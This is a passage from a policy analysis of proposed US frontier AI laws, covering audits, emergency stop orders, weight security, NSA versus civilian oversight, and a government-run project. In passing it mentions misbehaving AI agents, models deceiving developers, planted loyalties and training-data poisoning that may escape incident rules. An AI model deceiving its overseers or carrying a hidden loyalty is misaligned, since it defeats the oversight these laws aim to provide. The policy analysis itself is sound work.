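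In other respects the bill addresses complaints about today's voluntary commitments. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could not escape its duties by rewriting its framework. Auditors and verifiers could see unredacted records, though the company could require them to read the records on its premises and could forbid the yearly auditor to take notes. The verifier would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. The company could cut trade secrets and security details from the public version, but officials could demand the full text.

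The verifier's task may be too hard, though, because it has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and no one can yet measure the risk of losing control. A verifier that made a mistake in good faith would also face few consequences, since victims could sue it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The main check on it would be the Under Secretary's power to withdraw its licence. The developer also hires its own verifier, as companies hire their accountants, so a great deal would depend on the rules against conflicts of interest, which the Under Secretary would still have to write.

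Fines reach $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a year of violations would cost a firm $365 million. In the hypothetical example of a firm choosing its standard of protection, moving from strong to very strong security cost $350 million. Complying would therefore be slightly cheaper than paying the fines, even before counting the theft losses the firm would avoid.

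### The power to stop a model

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's training, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The Secretary could also make an order conditional on safeguards or security measures, for example by forbidding a company to run a model until it had fixed a security flaw in its network.

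An order would go through two stages. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without notice if there was no time to give it. The company could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. The provisional order would lapse within 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly if fresh findings supported each renewal. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

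These limits would have improved on the government's actions of June 2026, when Anthropic said that officials had not told it what the security concern was. But until a provisional order becomes final, a court could hear only a constitutional challenge. A company could therefore lose 45 days of business because an official was mistaken, and could appeal the mistake only to that official's own department. Such an order is reasonable in a real emergency, but a hostile administration could use one to do a company serious harm, especially as the bill defines "imminent" to include any risk that is "present or impending".

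The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials tried to use another law for that purpose, the company could ask a court to stop them. The clause would limit improvised action, but officials could get around it by giving a different reason, such as foreign policy for an export control or supplier unreliability for a Pentagon blacklisting.

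Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would also take power from the states by barring them from placing new obligations on developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Those areas cover most of SB 53. California's protection for whistleblowers might survive because it is not clearly in any of them. That would matter because the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. An employee could send the government a confidential incident report but would have no new protection under the Act against being fired for it.

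### Where the bills stand

None of these bills had become law by early December. In late August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member, was still pressing for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act and, after the Hugging Face incident, wanted to add language on containing models, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

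The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of September 2025, S.2938, would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those who refused. Developers would also have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. This would give inspectors what they need to check whether someone had planted a hidden loyalty in a model, but it would also create another copy that could be stolen.

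*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators pressed for a vote in September, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". But House Speaker Mike Johnson indicated that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Two weeks later, Trump signed an accord asking companies to monitor their models' alignment.

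A third effort involved the Republican Ted Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. People close to the talks thought theirs was the only bill with a chance before 2027, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that included a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and a clause overriding state laws. The talks had stalled by the end of September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying that any committee work would have to wait until after the election.

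On 29 September, the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). His objection does not show how the full Senate would have voted on the bill.

Any bill that has not become law lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors have to start again.

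### Guarding weights and watching conduct

Separating the duties to secure weights from the duties on a developer's conduct brings out a surprising gap.

| Measure | Securing weights | The developer's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | No duty | No duty; voluntary access before release |
| August framework | Secure storage and access records during the review | Limits on staff use during the review |
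| September accord | No specific commitment | Monitoring, internal checks, outside audit and board oversight |
| SB 53 | Publish and follow its own security practices | Framework, incident reports and whistleblower protection |
| EU Code of Practice | Set a security goal and meet it | Risk assessments, outside evaluation and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act | Meet a federal minimum; report theft or tampering | Framework, audits, verifiers and emergency orders |
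| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No general standard | Government testing before deployment |

Theft should be the easiest threat for companies and officials to agree on, yet no federal measure in force sets a standard for guarding model weights. The accord, by contrast, contains four layers of commitments about conduct. Timing probably explains much of this difference, because the accord followed a summer of misbehaving AI agents and there has been no confirmed theft of a frontier model to prompt a similar response.

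Even the FRONTIER Act protects only part of what thieves and saboteurs might target. Its security clause covers weights but not the research secrets that a rival state might value more. Its incident list includes unauthorised changes to weights, which covers an intruder editing a finished model. But if someone plants corrupted documents in the training data, the company's own authorised training run changes the weights, so a lawyer could argue that no incident had occurred. A short amendment adding training data and training code to both clauses would fix this.

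### A security agency or a civilian one

Security agencies have advantages in intelligence, expertise and speed. The NSA knows which foreign services are trying to break into American companies, and much of that knowledge has to stay classified. Some of its staff attack networks for a living, so they can judge a model's hacking ability better than most civilian inspectors can. It also already has the cleared staff and secure buildings that a new office would need years to acquire.

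Trahan takes the opposite view, and Nolan quotes her as arguing that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The August framework is evidence for her view, because legislators and rival firms could not contest definitions they had never read. Secrecy also hides mistakes from people who could correct them. This matters most for loss of control, where researchers still need to debate the evidence. The NSA has no special expertise in alignment, and methods for getting secrets from foreign spies would not show whether a model tends to deceive its developer.

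A civilian department can also have conflicts of interest. The Commerce Department exists partly to promote American business, so it may be reluctant to halt a leading exporter's best product. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split it up in 1974, after critics said it put promotion ahead of safety. The regulatory half became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the other half eventually became part of the Department of Energy, where Hawley and Blumenthal would put their testing programme. That department's laboratories have more expertise in nuclear weapons than any AI company, but the department also uses a lot of AI and has an interest in getting the best models.

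Civilian control does not guarantee openness or fair treatment. The Commerce Department is normally responsible for export controls, and in June officials used them to restrict Anthropic's models without a public explanation. The procedures an agency must follow may matter more than which agency is in charge.

Warner's proposals would use both kinds of agency. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* describes his bill S.5061, which would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. A legislative text from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian body within the Commerce Department. The text defines a frontier model by its actual or potential performance at tasks that seriously threaten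 security, the economy or public health. That definition is much closer to Biden's than to the hacking threshold in Trump's order.

Dividing the work by threat seems better than giving it all to one agency. The NSA is well placed to warn companies about spies, test their defences and measure how well a model can hack. A civilian inspector is better placed to examine training, internal deployment and the conduct of executives, and to publish what it finds. But a loyalty planted in a model may be both a foreign operation and an executive's crime, and each agency may leave it to the other. A law could reduce that risk by giving the civilian inspector the lead and requiring the NSA to share what it knows with the inspector's cleared staff.

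### The request to pause cryptography research

A dispute in December 2026 concerned a security agency's direct dealings with developers. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. The NSA wanted any further work to go through a small team that coordinated with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found with AI.

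The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, announced no pause. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The NSA had good reasons to worry. A software company can often repair a flaw within days, but replacing a weak encryption method across banks, phones and government networks can take years, and anyone who learns of the weakness in the meantime could exploit it. The agency probably also knows better than the companies which systems depend on which methods.

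Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts the need for careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If that is right, a pause would more reliably delay the people who would repair a weakness than it would delay a foreign intelligence service looking for it. This is a strong argument against a long pause, but a weaker one against a few weeks of secrecy while experts confirm a result and prepare a replacement.

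The NSA also has a conflict of interest in judging how long that secrecy should last, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones and could exploit a weakness that stayed secret. In 2014 NIST withdrew a standard method of generating random numbers after leaked documents led many cryptographers to believe that the NSA had built a weakness into it. Nobody has shown that the agency was acting on this interest in December, but outsiders cannot rule it out when the request is private.

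A civilian body could receive the same findings in secret, consult the NSA about the danger, and set a date for publication. The agency could ask to postpone publication by giving written reasons. The companies would know who had the authority to make the request and when it would end. A private request leaves a company to guess what will happen if it declines, and the agency that made this request also decides which of the company's models count as covered frontier models.

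### One project run by the government

Some people would go further and have the government build the most capable models itself, or merge the leading companies into a single project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as humans in all areas. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the Department of Energy draw up precautionary options, including nationalisation, for dealing with superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise.

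The best argument for a single project is that it would address both theft and the pressure to rush. A government could put the weights on an isolated network, vet everyone who worked there and defend the site against other states, which is roughly what RAND's SL5 requires. The project would also have no American rival, so it could use its lead over China to run safety tests.

However, officials would then be overseeing themselves. An inspector could order a private company to stop work on a dangerous model, but in a secret national project would report to people whose careers, and perhaps a war plan, depended on its success. There would be no equally capable American models outside the project to check its models for planted loyalties. The project would also give a president or a project director the exclusive access that worries Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. Foreign governments might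 see it as a bid for military dominance and respond with sabotage or a faster programme of their own.

The earlier formula shows how much extra danger would cancel the gain from a single project. Suppose, using invented figures, that the project cut the chance of theft from 30% to 10%, and that a stolen copy had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risk from the developer's own copy stayed at 2%, the total risk would fall from 4.9% to 3.0%. If secrecy and concentrated power doubled the risk from the developer's copy to 4%, the total would return to about where it started. A doubling does not seem far-fetched for a project with no outside critics.

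A government could get much of the security without the merger. It could build protected data centres where several companies train and run their newest models, each kept separate from the others. The companies would still race one another, so a rule on testing would have to apply to all of them. But the state would guard the buildings without owning the models, and companies could still use their models to check one another's. The guards would also need oversight, because anyone who controls the power supply to every leading model can threaten to switch off a company that displeases the president.
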